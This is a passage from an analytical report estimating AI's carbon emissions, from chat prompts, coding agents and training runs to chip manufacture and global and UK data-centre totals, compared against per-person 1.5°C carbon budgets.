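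| Data-centre overhead | × 1.10 | 3,373 kWh |
| Carbon intensity (US average) | × 0.341 kg of CO2e per kWh | 1,150 kg |
| Share of embodied emissions | 164 kg ÷ 4 years | 41 kg |
| Total | | 1,191 kg |

The overhead of 1.10 is typical of the largest cloud companies. At the worldwide average of 1.56, the electricity alone would cause 1,630 kg.

A chip serves many people, so the next step is to divide its emissions among the requests it processes. Companies can do this from their own records, but outsiders have to run similar models on test machines. These tests often process one request at a time, while a commercial service processes many together. The white paper cites research finding that such tests overstate the energy per request by 4 to 20 times.

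### Company figures for a typical prompt

The most detailed company figure comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured electricity use at the power supplies of the machines that run its Gemini assistant. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). This includes the AI chips, their host computers, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and the data centre's overhead. It excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside the data centre. A narrower measurement, mostly of the active chips, would have given 0.10 Wh.

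OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues note that he did not explain how the company measured this figure or what it included, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT really uses more energy per query than Gemini.

The French company Mistral AI published emissions instead of energy. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 1.14 grams of CO2e for a reply of 400 tokens, or about a page of text. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

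| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | not given |
| Emissions | 0.03 g of CO2e | not given | 1.14 g of CO2e |
| Unit | median text prompt | average query | 400-token reply |
| Making the hardware | AI chips included | not stated | servers included |
| Electricity accounting | purchased clean power | no emissions figure | local grid |

Mistral's emissions per reply are 38 times Google's, but much of that difference comes from the accounting. Google deducts the clean power it buys. At the average US carbon intensity, Google's 0.24 Wh per reply would produce about 0.08 grams of emissions, reducing the ratio to about 14 (own arithmetic). Mistral also counts more of the hardware, and its reply may be longer than a typical Gemini answer. The two figures therefore can't show which company's model is more efficient.

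These figures also go out of date quickly. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year before the measurement. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Google was still the only leading developer to have published such detailed per-prompt figures as of August 2026.

### Why the median prompt says little about agents

Google's "median" describes a typical model more than a typical prompt. The company calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and used the average for the model that handled the middle prompt in that order. Long or difficult requests sent to more demanding models hardly affect the result, however much energy they use.

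A single prompt to an AI agent can also start a long series of model calls. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), the software developer Simon Couch describes how this happens with the coding agent Claude Code. Before he types anything, it has loaded almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. When he asks it to look around a project, the model requests a list of files, then some of the files, and so on, processing the entire conversation again at each step. His median session involved only five messages from him but 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens. He estimates that this session used 41 Wh, about 140 times as much as a typical chat query, and that a median working day used 1,300 Wh.

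In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather got higher figures from his own logs. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh. At the published rates for chat prompts, the same number of prompts would have used 0.3 kWh. His median session used about 0.6 kWh and his average day 3.0 kWh, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9 kWh. On his heaviest day, when several agents worked on a large geographical analysis, he used 11 kWh.

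Hausfather's median session used about 15 times as much energy as Couch's because it involved about 17 times as many tokens. Their methods of converting tokens into energy gave similar results, at 60 and 69 Wh per million tokens respectively (own arithmetic). Both men are heavy users, and neither log represents average use of coding agents.

If those eight weeks were typical, Hausfather's use would come to 1.1 megawatt-hours a year. At the average US carbon intensity, that is about 370 kg of CO2e, with a range of 150 to 730 kg. The estimate leaves out training and the manufacture of the hardware.

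### How tokens become energy

Claude Code records the exact number of tokens, but Anthropic, its developer, has not published how much energy each token uses. Both authors therefore needed a conversion factor from another source.

Couch started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a query with 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, so he assumed that an output token also takes five times the energy. He calls this assumption "pretty silly", and prices also reflect business strategy. The assumption gives 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate for a short query would have given only about 110 Wh per million input tokens.

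Hausfather's central estimate uses the factors in the white paper *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*: 320 Wh per million input tokens and 960 Wh per million output tokens. Watershed derived them from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median prompt by assuming that this prompt involves 500 tokens. Google has not published the token count, and if it were 1,000, both factors would be half as large. Google's figure already includes the data centre's overhead, so the white paper appears to count it twice by multiplying by PUE. With a PUE of 1.10, the error is only about 10 percent.

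The largest uncertainty is how much energy is used for tokens that the model has already processed. To avoid repeating all the work at each step, the system stores intermediate results in a cache and reads them back. These cache reads made up 96 percent of Hausfather's tokens, and the text the model wrote made up 0.4 percent. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cache reads, so he assumed that they take a tenth of the energy. The table reconstructs his estimate from these rounded shares (own arithmetic).

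| Kind of token | Millions of tokens | Wh per million | kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3,072 | 32 | 98 |
| New input | 115 | 320 | 37 |
| Output | 13 | 960 | 12 |
| Total | 3,200 | | 147 |
| Total with 10 percent overhead | | | 162 |

The result is close to his 170 kWh. If a cache read took 1 percent of the energy of new input, the total would be 65 kWh, and at 25 percent it would be 325 kWh. These totals nearly match the ends of his published range of 70 to 330 kWh, so nearly all of the range comes from this one assumption. Two other conversion methods gave results within the range, but they aren't an independent check because they also infer the energy of cache reads from prices.

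*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) calculates energy use from how a model processes a request. The model first processes the input in parallel, then writes the output one token at a time. Caching saves most of the work on the input, but the model still reads the whole cache for every token it writes. The paper applies this method to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the median request to GitHub's coding agent, which has 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them cached.

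| Request | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| 5,000 new input tokens | 138 |
| 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them cached | 669 |
| 68,000 input tokens, none cached | 1,788 |

Even with caching, the agent's request uses 4.8 times as much energy as the shorter one. Each cached token adds about a third as much energy as a new one would (own arithmetic), which is above the top of Hausfather's range. The fraction would probably be lower in a larger model, because the energy for processing new input grows with the square of the model's width, while the energy for reading the cache grows only in proportion to the width. The calculation covers a single chip and leaves out the savings from processing many requests together. Measurements in *Towards Green AI* (2026) confirm that longer inputs can increase the energy used per output token, though not in every model.

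A rough check against Anthropic's revenue supports the size of these estimates. Couch's typical day cost about $17.50 at Anthropic's prices, which works out to roughly 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, the company's annual revenue of about $10 billion at the time implies an average of 85 megawatts for answering requests. An Epoch AI researcher independently put the figure at more than 80 megawatts.

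### Training

The same formula applies to training, which is a one-off job. Developers sometimes disclose how many hours their chips ran. When they don't, analysts can estimate the hours by dividing the number of calculations by a chip's speed. For a language model, the number of calculations is about six times its number of parameters (adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens it was trained on.

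*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It estimates that training them emitted 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, give or take 24,000. Its estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is 8,176 tonnes, close to the disclosed 8,930. Other estimates were less accurate, such as 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, compared with a disclosed 1,900. Among models with disclosed emissions, about three quarters of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure, after the most extreme errors were excluded.

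The 60,000 tonnes exclude closed models such as GPT and Claude. They also exclude failed runs and experiments, which can emit more than the final run. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites an analysis of company filings that found final training runs take up less than half of the computing used for research and development.

The power supply makes a large difference to emissions. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) compares two older models of almost the same size. Training GPT-3 caused 552 tonnes of emissions, while training BLOOM in France caused only 30. GPT-3's training used three times as much electricity, and each kilowatt-hour caused 7.5 times the emissions.

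Mistral AI reports emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e for its model Mistral Large 2. The company lists this figure as the footprint of training but also describes it as the total "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* takes it to cover both training and use, which seems the better reading. If so, dividing the 20,400 tonnes among users and then adding 1.14 grams for each reply would count some emissions twice.

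Disclosed figures can mislead in other ways. The white paper quotes Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.3 70B, along with 7 million hours of chip time. At 700 watts per chip, a 10 percent overhead and the US average carbon intensity, those hours would produce only about 1,840 tonnes (own arithmetic), so the published total probably covers several models.

The table divides 10,000 tonnes of training emissions among a model's users and its years of service (own arithmetic).

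| Users | In service for one year | In service for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 kg per user per year | 5 kg |
| 100 million | 100 g | 50 g |
| 1 billion | 10 g | 5 g |

Dividing training emissions equally among users is simple, but it gives someone who asks one question a week the same share as someone who runs agents all day. Dividing by tokens accounts for how much each person uses the model. Watershed spreads 10,000 tonnes of training emissions over 100 trillion tokens, or 0.1 kg per million tokens. In its example, training makes up about a third of the AI emissions of a company that uses 17.6 billion tokens a year. That share would fall to 5 percent if the model served ten times as many tokens over its lifetime, and rise to 83 percent if it served a tenth as many. No leading developer publishes this lifetime total.

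Dividing training emissions by tokens is unreliable for agents. At 0.1 kg per million tokens, Hausfather's 21 billion tokens a year would add 2.1 tonnes for training, more than five times the emissions from his electricity (own arithmetic). But the estimate of 100 trillion tokens is based on short chats, while almost all of his tokens are cache reads. Dividing training emissions by the energy each user's requests take would avoid this mismatch, because cache reads would count for less.

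Whatever the method, the shares must add up to the original total. Spreading emissions over several years doesn't delay them, so a yearly account of the world's emissions should count them all in the year of the training run.

### Making the chips

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the embodied emissions of 174 Nvidia cards for professional use, released between 2013 and 2024. Their formula adds up three parts:

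**emissions of one card = chip area × 1.97 kg per cm² + memory × 1.84 kg per gigabyte + 33.4 kg**

The fixed 33.4 kg covers the circuit board, casing, heat sink and transport of the components. An A100 card has an 8.26 cm² chip and 40 gigabytes of memory, so the formula gives 123 kg of CO2e, made up of 16 kg for the chip, 74 kg for the memory and the fixed 33 kg. Over the period, the footprint of a new card rose from about 50 to about 200 kg, mainly because manufacturers added more memory. Newer cards also do far more calculations, so emissions per calculation can fall even as emissions per card rise.

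Morand and colleagues calculated a footprint of 225 kg for the H100, while Nvidia gives 164 kg. Part of the gap seems to come from the version of the card. Their figure for memory implies 96 gigabytes, but the usual H100 has 80, for which their formula gives 197 kg (own arithmetic). They also assume that a gigabyte of memory always takes up the same area, although manufacturers have been fitting more into less space, so they probably exaggerate the increase in footprint over time. But they use data from an older manufacturing process for the main chip, which understates the emissions from making the newest ones. Even Nvidia's lower figure for the H100 is about three times the footprint of a card from 2013.

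In the example at the start of this section, making the chip accounts for 3 percent of yearly emissions. With Norway's electricity, at 0.03 kg per kilowatt-hour, the share would be 29 percent (own arithmetic). Emissions from making the servers, racks and buildings add to this share. *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, by Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out Mistral's assessment, reports that hardware and data centres make up a significant share of the total, but that manufacturers publish too little data to measure it precisely.

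Dividing embodied emissions by tokens causes the same problem as it does for training. Watershed's factor of 0.017 kg per million tokens would give Hausfather about 350 kg a year for hardware. The factor is based on a chip processing 2.4 billion tokens a year, so his use would have kept almost nine chips busy all year. At half power, those chips would have used about 27,000 kWh, compared with his estimate of 1,100 kWh. Dividing embodied emissions in proportion to energy, as in the example, gives about 13 kg (own arithmetic), which is much more plausible.

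### Which electricity to count

**Location-based** accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grid that supplies the data centre. **Market-based** accounting instead uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has paid for. A company can sign a contract with a wind farm, or buy certificates for clean power generated elsewhere, and count that electricity as its own. Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for training is location-based, and its market-based figure for the same training is zero.

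Contracts can reduce emissions if they pay for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. Market-based accounting rewards companies for doing this, which is why *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends reporting both figures. But a certificate from an existing wind farm may only change who gets the credit. The farm may also not be generating when the data centre needs power. Carbone 4 argues that the current rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up the shift to clean power.

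Both methods usually use averages. **Marginal** accounting instead estimates how much emissions rise because of additional demand. Suppose half of a grid's electricity comes from nuclear plants and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The grid's average is 200 grams. If a new data centre opens and only the gas plants can produce more, each kilowatt-hour it uses adds 400 grams. Over several years, the increase depends on what energy companies build to meet the demand, which could be solar farms or more gas plants. Analysts call the rate that accounts for this construction the long-run marginal rate. It suits large and growing loads such as AI, but it depends on a forecast, and researchers disagree about how to calculate it.

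The table applies these methods to the H100 from the first example and includes 41 kg for manufacture. The calculations are this report's own and use the invented marginal rate above.

| Method | Grams of CO2e per kWh | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 341 | 1,191 kg |
| Local grid, eastern United States | 282 | 992 kg |
| Same grid, purchases cover half | 141 | 517 kg |
| Purchases cover everything | 0 | 41 kg |
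| Marginal, gas plant | 400 | 1,390 kg |

Location-based accounting with average carbon intensity suits a carbon budget best. The budget is a fixed total that everyone shares, so the emissions assigned to all activities have to add up to what people actually emit. Grid averages do this because they divide a grid's emissions among all its users. Market-based figures add up only if everyone else stops counting the clean power that a company has claimed, but most household and small-business footprints use the ordinary grid average, so the same wind farm lowers both the company's figure and theirs. Marginal rates don't add up either, because if every user of the grid in the example were assigned 400 grams, the total would be twice the grid's real emissions.

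The marginal rate is still the right one for deciding whether to build another data centre, because it estimates how much of the remaining budget that decision would use. Grid averages also leave out power plants on a data centre's own site, so the emissions of those plants have to be counted directly. About 30 percent of planned US data-centre capacity is due to have its own generation, nearly three quarters of it from gas.

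## AI users, models and data centres set against the budget

Bordage and colleagues found that AI emissions of 277 million tonnes in 2030 would use up the yearly budget of 281 million people, at 985 kg each. That per-person figure is not based on the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. If it were, the same emissions would use up the yearly share of 133 million people at 2,083 kg each, 442 million at 626 kg or 1.6 billion at 175 kg (own arithmetic, as are all later shares of the budget).

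All three amounts are based on a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C. The 2,083 kg figure is out of date and far too high. The 626 kg figure is close to the yearly amount the 2026 budget allows if it is spread out until 2050, and 175 kg is the yearly amount if it is spread out until 2100.

Converting electricity into emissions also requires a carbon intensity. One can calculate it for data centres worldwide from figures published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts the emissions from their electricity at about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year, when they used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours. That is 434 grams per kilowatt-hour. In its April 2026 update, the IEA expects emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. Divided by the 485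 billion kilowatt-hours used, that is 361 grams per kilowatt-hour (own arithmetic in both cases). The calculations below use a round 400 grams.

### Chat users and agent users

Someone who sends a chatbot 20 prompts a day, at 0.3 watt-hours each, uses 2.2 kilowatt-hours a year. The resulting emissions are 0.9 kg, or about 0.14% of a 626 kg budget.

The table compares this person with heavier users. The figures for coding agents are based on an assumed 250 working days a year and the daily averages that Couch and Hausfather estimated from their own logs. Hausfather has low and high rows because it is uncertain how much energy cache reads use.

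| Use | Electricity per year | Emissions per year | Share of 175 kg | Share of 626 kg | Share of 2,083 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chat prompts a day | 2.2 kWh | 0.9 kg | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| 20 long reasoning prompts a day | 241 kWh | 96 kg | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Coding agent, Couch (1.3 kWh a day) | 325 kWh | 130 kg | 74% | 21% | 6% |
| Coding agent, Hausfather, low (1.2 kWh) | 300 kWh | 120 kg | 69% | 19% | 6% |
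| Coding agent, Hausfather, central (3.0 kWh) | 750 kWh | 300 kg | 171% | 48% | 14% |
| Coding agent, Hausfather, high (5.9 kWh) | 1,475 kWh | 590 kg | 337% | 94% | 28% |

The result for ordinary chat hardly depends on the assumptions. Even under the strictest budget, chat uses only half a percent, and a person would have to send more than 1,400 prompts a day to use a tenth of 626 kg. Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams per reply, which includes emissions from making the servers, raises the yearly total to 8 kg, or 1.3 percent of 626 kg.

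*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (Kron, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of around 10 grams of CO2e per query, and puts the resulting damage to future generations at about 40 cents. At 20 queries a day, that would be 73 kg a year, or 12 percent of 626 kg. But 10 grams is more than 300 times what Google reports for its median prompt and about nine times Mistral's figure, so it is a poor guide to a short text reply, though it may be closer for a long task. The damage estimate works out at $40,000 per tonne of CO2, so it depends heavily on how Kron values harm in the distant future.

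The row for reasoning prompts uses a measurement that Schön and colleagues quote. In tests of 30 language models, a short query to GPT-4o used around 0.42 watt-hours, while a long prompt to models that write out long chains of reasoning, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, used more than 33 watt-hours. Few people send 20 such prompts a day, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The IEA estimates that the energy for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But it also finds that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text, so the savings on each task don't necessarily reduce the energy a person uses in a year.

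Agents are the only kind of use in the table that can take up someone's whole budget. At the central estimate, a programmer who works like Hausfather emits 300 kg a year through agent use. That is almost half of the 626 kg budget and leaves 326 kg for food, heating and travel. It would use up a 175 kg budget by the end of July. The low and high energy estimates for the same work range from 19 to 94 percent of the 626 kg budget, so the agent could be a moderate part of the budget or nearly all of it.

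These logs come from two enthusiasts, and the emissions come from their work. If a programmer uses an agent to write software for a million customers, it is reasonable to assign the emissions to the customers, just as the emissions from a bakery's ovens are assigned to the people who eat the bread. Each customer's share of the 300 kg would then be 0.3 grams. An analyst can assign the emissions to the programmer or to the customers, but assigning them to both would count the same 300 kg twice.

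When researchers estimate the emissions from their own use of AI, a single assumption can also greatly change the resulting share of the carbon budget. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reports the emissions from having Microsoft Copilot read three studies at a time, in 130 rounds of about 20,000 tokens each. It assumes 0.05 watt-hours per token, which gives 130 kilowatt-hours and 39 kg of CO2, or 6 percent of a 626 kg budget. With the factors Hausfather used, from Watershed's white paper, the same tokens would take about 0.9 kilowatt-hours and cause less than 0.3 kg, or 0.04 percent of the budget (own arithmetic). The higher figure applies one rate to every token, about 50 times Watershed's rate for writing and more than 150 times its rate for reading, and the model read nearly all of these tokens rather than writing them.

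### A training run in budgets and in grams

The 8,930 tonnes that Meta disclosed for training Llama 3.1 405B equal the annual budgets of 4,300 people at 2,083 kg, 14,300 people at 626 kg or 51,000 people at 175 kg. If 100 million people use the model, each person's share is 89 grams, or 0.014 percent of a 626 kg budget. (Meta does not know how many people use it, because anyone can download and run the model, so the 100 million is only an illustration.)

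Both results describe the same 8,930 tonnes. Dividing 14,300 budgets among 100 million users gives 0.014 percent of a budget each, or about 89 grams. The first result sounds alarming because it compares the emissions from work done for a very large group with the allowances of individuals. The second sounds harmless because 89 grams seems too little to matter.

The per-user figure is useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, while a regulator needs the total, as with Masley's figures for GPT-4. Emissions from training thousands of such models, each with few users, would add up even if no single run looked large. If this model had only a million users, its training would take 1.4 percent of each user's 626 kg, about ten times as much as a year of chatting.

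Training the model, like the collider tunnel, produced a one-off emission, so a person's whole remaining share of the carbon budget is a better comparison than a yearly allowance. That share was 15.9 tonnes at the start of 2026, and training emitted about 560 times as much. This figure doesn't depend on how long the budget has to last, whereas today's yearly allowance is 626 kg if it has to last until 2050 and 175 kg if it has to last until 2100.

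Newer training runs are probably much larger. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* (DSIT, 2025) cites a report that Google's Gemini Ultra needed 35 megawatts to train, and adds that leading models could need power on the scale of gigawatts by 2029. Training a model for 100 days at one gigawatt would use 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours and emit 960,000 tonnes, equal to 1.5 million annual per-person budgets of 626 kg. Shared among a billion users, that would be just under 1 kg each, about the same as the emissions from 20 prompts a day for a year (own arithmetic).

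Answering requests for a popular service soon uses more electricity than training the model did. *Carbon Footprint Evaluation of Code Generation through LLM as a Service* (2025) quotes an estimate that ChatGPT uses 564 megawatt-hours a day. At that rate, it would have matched the 1,287 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3 in a little over two days. Schön and colleagues report that ChatGPT now handles around 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.3 watt-hours per prompt, this would cause about 110,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions a year, equal to the annual budgets of 175,000 people at 626 kg each.

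### Data centres worldwide

All those ChatGPT prompts would use less than 0.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a tiny part of what data centres use. The IEA similarly estimates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would need less than 4 billion kilowatt-hours, under 1 percent of data-centre consumption. Multiplying chat prompts by users will therefore miss nearly all of the industry's emissions, so it is safer to start from the industry's total.

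Data centres used 485 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives world consumption as 28,600 billion kilowatt-hours, so data centres used 1.7 percent of the total. The IEA expects them to use 950 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand.

Electricity consumption by centres that specialise in AI grew by 50 percent in 2025. The agency's summary gives growth rates for these centres but no total. According to Kauf's IEA slides, *Powering the Digital Economy* (2026), their consumption will triple between 2025 and 2030, while that of conventional centres will rise by 40 percent. Combined with the data-centre totals of 485 billion kilowatt-hours for 2025 and the projected total for 2030, these rates imply that AI centres used roughly 170 billion kilowatt-hours in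 2025 and will use 510 billion in 2030 (own arithmetic from rounded rates). Their share of data-centre electricity would then rise from 35 percent in 2025 to just over half in 2030. These figures exclude AI that runs in conventional centres.

The IEA's newest emissions projection comes from its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency attributes the 70 percent rise mainly to AI. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubles over the same period, so the IEA must expect the CO₂ emitted per kilowatt-hour to fall by about 15 percent, which is slow for an industry that buys more renewable power than any other. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese report on the outlook, explains that these purchases can't keep up with demand and that most of the extra emissions come from gas and coal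 plants.

The table divides the emissions among everyone in the world, including people who never go online. It assumes that emissions are 180 million tonnes today and that AI data centres have the same carbon intensity as other data centres. It uses a population of 8.2 billion now, 8.6 billion in 2030 and 8.9 billion in 2035. The last row comes from IEA (2025) slides, which show that emissions could reach 500 million tonnes in 2035.

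| | Million tonnes a year | Per head | Share of 175 kg | Share of 626 kg | Share of 2,083 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, now | 180 | 22 kg | 13% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| AI centres only, now | 63 | 8 kg | 4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| All data centres, 2030 | 306 | 36 kg | 20% | 6% | 1.7% |
| AI centres only, 2030 | 164 | 19 kg | 11% | 3% | 0.9% |
| All data centres, 2035 | 350 | 39 kg | 22% | 6% | 1.9% |
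| All data centres, 2035, higher figure | 500 | 56 kg | 32% | 9% | 2.7% |

All these figures cover only electricity, not the making of chips and buildings. The rows for 2030 and 2035 also make the industry's emissions look too small, because they compare future emissions with budgets that the world will have largely used up by then.

Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* puts data centres at 0.5 percent of the world's CO2 emissions in 2024 and cites an IEA projection of 1 percent by 2030, or 1.4 percent if the industry grows faster. Their share of a 626 kg per-person budget is about seven times their 2024 share of emissions. At 0.5 percent of emissions, data centres can't be a main cause of the world exceeding its carbon budget, and closing all of them would make the remaining 130 billion tonnes last only a few days longer.

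Over a longer period, data centres take a noticeable share of the remaining carbon budget. If their emissions rise linearly from 180 million tonnes in 2025 to 306 million in 2030, and then to 350 million in 2035, they will emit about 2.9 billion tonnes in the ten years from 2026. That is 2.3 percent of the remaining 130 billion tonnes. If emissions then stayed at 350 million tonnes a year until 2050, the share would reach 6 percent (own arithmetic).

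The average per head does not distinguish AI users from everyone else. If one billion people caused all the emissions from AI centres, each person's share would be 63 kg a year, or 10 percent of a 626 kg budget. That is 70 times the estimate for someone who sends 20 prompts a day. Training, agents, video generation and AI systems that companies run for their own purposes must make up most of the difference. A chat user who adds up only their own prompts therefore gets the right figure for those prompts, but it is far below the industry's emissions per user.

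A large site's emissions depend heavily on its power supply. According to the Chinese report, fewer than 100 planned AI projects have a combined demand of 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand, or an average of more than 500 megawatts each. A site that draws 500 megawatts all year uses 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours. On gas power, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would emit 1.75 million tonnes, or 2.8 million annual budgets of 626 kg. On Norway's grid, at 30 grams, it would emit 131,000 tonnes, or 210,000 budgets.

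Most new sites will not have power like Norway's. *МЭА* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, reports that the IEA expects coal to supply around half of the electricity for data centres in China by 2030, and renewables to supply 70 percent in the European Union. The IEA expects gas to supply 60 percent in the United States, a figure that Common Dreams' *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) also gives. Some of that gas power will come from plants on the data centres' own land. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may be running by 2030, mostly in the United States, and calculates that, for a reliable supply, developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they need.

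### The UK's 123 million tonnes

In April 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) raised its estimate of the country's AI emissions about a hundredfold. In the first version of its annex, from July 2025, it had estimated 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes, less than 0.05 percent of the national total. The new estimate is 34 to 123 million tonnes over the ten years to 2035, or 0.9 to 3.4 percent of the UK's projected emissions.

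The old figure was too low to be right. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* compared it with the 11.2 gigawatts of AI computing that DSIT expected by 2035 in the same scenario. For both numbers to hold, generating each kilowatt-hour would have had to emit less than 2 grams of CO2, while the government's target for the whole grid in 2030 is 50 grams.

Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) points out that the old figures appear to be for one year and the new ones for ten. Dividing the new upper figure of 123 million by the old one of 0.142 million therefore overstates the correction, giving an increase of more than 850 times. On a yearly basis, the upper figure rose 87-fold and the lower one 136-fold (own arithmetic), which fits the headline of Bambridge (2026), *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast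 100-fold*.

Gayle (2026), in the *Guardian* article *Officials hugely underestimated impact of AI datacentres on UK carbon emissions*, equated the 123 million tonnes with the emissions of 2.7 million people over ten years. That works out at 4.6 tonnes per person per year, so the comparison is with what people emit now. At the 1.5°C budget of 626 kg per person per year, the same emissions, which average 12.3 million tonnes a year, would use up the budgets of 20 million people for ten years.

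| Estimate | Million tonnes a year | People's budgets at 175 kg | At 626 kg | At 2,083 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, low | 3.4 | 19 million | 5.4 million | 1.6 million |
| DSIT, high | 12.3 | 70 million | 20 million | 5.9 million |

The UK has about 69 million inhabitants, so in the high case AI emissions would be 178 kg per inhabitant each year. That would be 28 percent of 626 kg and slightly more than 175 kg. It would be only 3.4 percent of the country's projected emissions, because people in the UK are on course to emit about eight times the 626 kg.

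DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), the official list of corrections, describes the method behind the 123 million figure. The model starts with the consultancy McKinsey's projections of demand for AI computing. It calculates how many chips would meet that demand and how much electricity they would use, then multiplies the electricity by the expected carbon intensity of the UK grid. It includes emissions from making the hardware and constructing the buildings, but excludes those from mining and the disposal of old equipment.

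The low and high cases differ in both demand and how clean the electricity is. The low case combines the smallest demand with a grid whose emissions fall below about 50 grams per kilowatt-hour by 2030. The high case combines the largest demand with a scenario called "Falling Short", in which the UK misses its target of net zero by 2050. A further scenario combines high demand with the cleaner grid, but DSIT's text gives no separate total for it, so readers can't tell from the text how much of the difference is due to demand and how much to the grid.

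The figure of 123 million tonnes is probably too high for emissions within the UK. The model assumes that the country builds enough data centres to meet demand, but according to the same annex, capacity could fall up to 5 gigawatts short by 2030. Even in McKinsey's most optimistic case for supply, the UK would have 8.2 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2035, not 11.2. Emissions from data centres built abroad instead would still use up the world's budget, but they would not belong in a British total. The figure also implies quite dirty electricity. If demand grew in a straight line from 0.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 11.2 gigawatts in 2035, each kilowatt-hour would have to cause about 240 grams of emissions, including the share for hardware (own arithmetic). That is well over half the emissions of gas power, while the government plans to get at least 95 percent of the UK's electricity from clean sources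 by 2030.

Estimates could also be too high. Carbon Brief and the campaign group Foxglove calculated emissions for 20 gigawatts of data centres, a demand figure from the energy regulator Ofgem. Computer Weekly gives their results as 3.4 million tonnes if gas supplies 5 percent of the electricity, and 68.1 million if it supplies 95 percent. The higher figure equals 109 million annual per-person budgets of 626 kg, more than the UK's population. But the 20 gigawatts come from a survey of how much grid power customers say they will want. The UK has about 1.6 gigawatts of data centres today and just over 8 gigawatts in planning or under construction, so much of that demand may never appear.

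### Use, grid or budget

The table compares how far each choice can move the result when everything else stays the same (own arithmetic).

| Choice | From | To | Result changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of use | 20 chat prompts a day | a coding agent at 3 kWh on 250 days | 340 |
| Grid | 30 grams per kWh (Norway) | 400 grams (gas) | 13 |
| Annual per-person budget | 2,083 kg | 175 kg | 12 |
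| Energy estimate for the same agent | 1.2 kWh a day | 5.9 kWh a day | 5 |

For an individual, the type of use matters most by far. Twenty chat prompts a day are a minor item under any realistic grid and budget. The agent user's result depends heavily on both the grid and the budget. On Norway's grid, 750 kilowatt-hours cause 23 kg of emissions, which is 1 percent of the most generous budget and 13 percent of the strictest. With gas power, the same work uses between 14 and 171 percent of the budget.

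Statistics for the industry as a whole already combine every type of use, so the largest source of disagreement is the budget. The IEA's two figures for 2035 differ by a factor of 1.4, while the choice between 175 and 2,083 kg changes the share twelvefold. Much of that difference is avoidable, since nobody should still use 2,083 kg as a current budget. The choice between 175 and 626 kg changes the share by a factor of 3.6 and depends on whether people will need to burn fuel until 2050 or until 2100.

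The grid is the only item in the table that governments and companies can change without anyone using less AI. In the calculation by Carbon Brief and Foxglove, the same 20 gigawatts emit 20 times as much on mostly gas power as on mostly clean power. That is a larger effect than switching from the most generous budget to the strictest.

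## Arguments for and against judging digital technology this way

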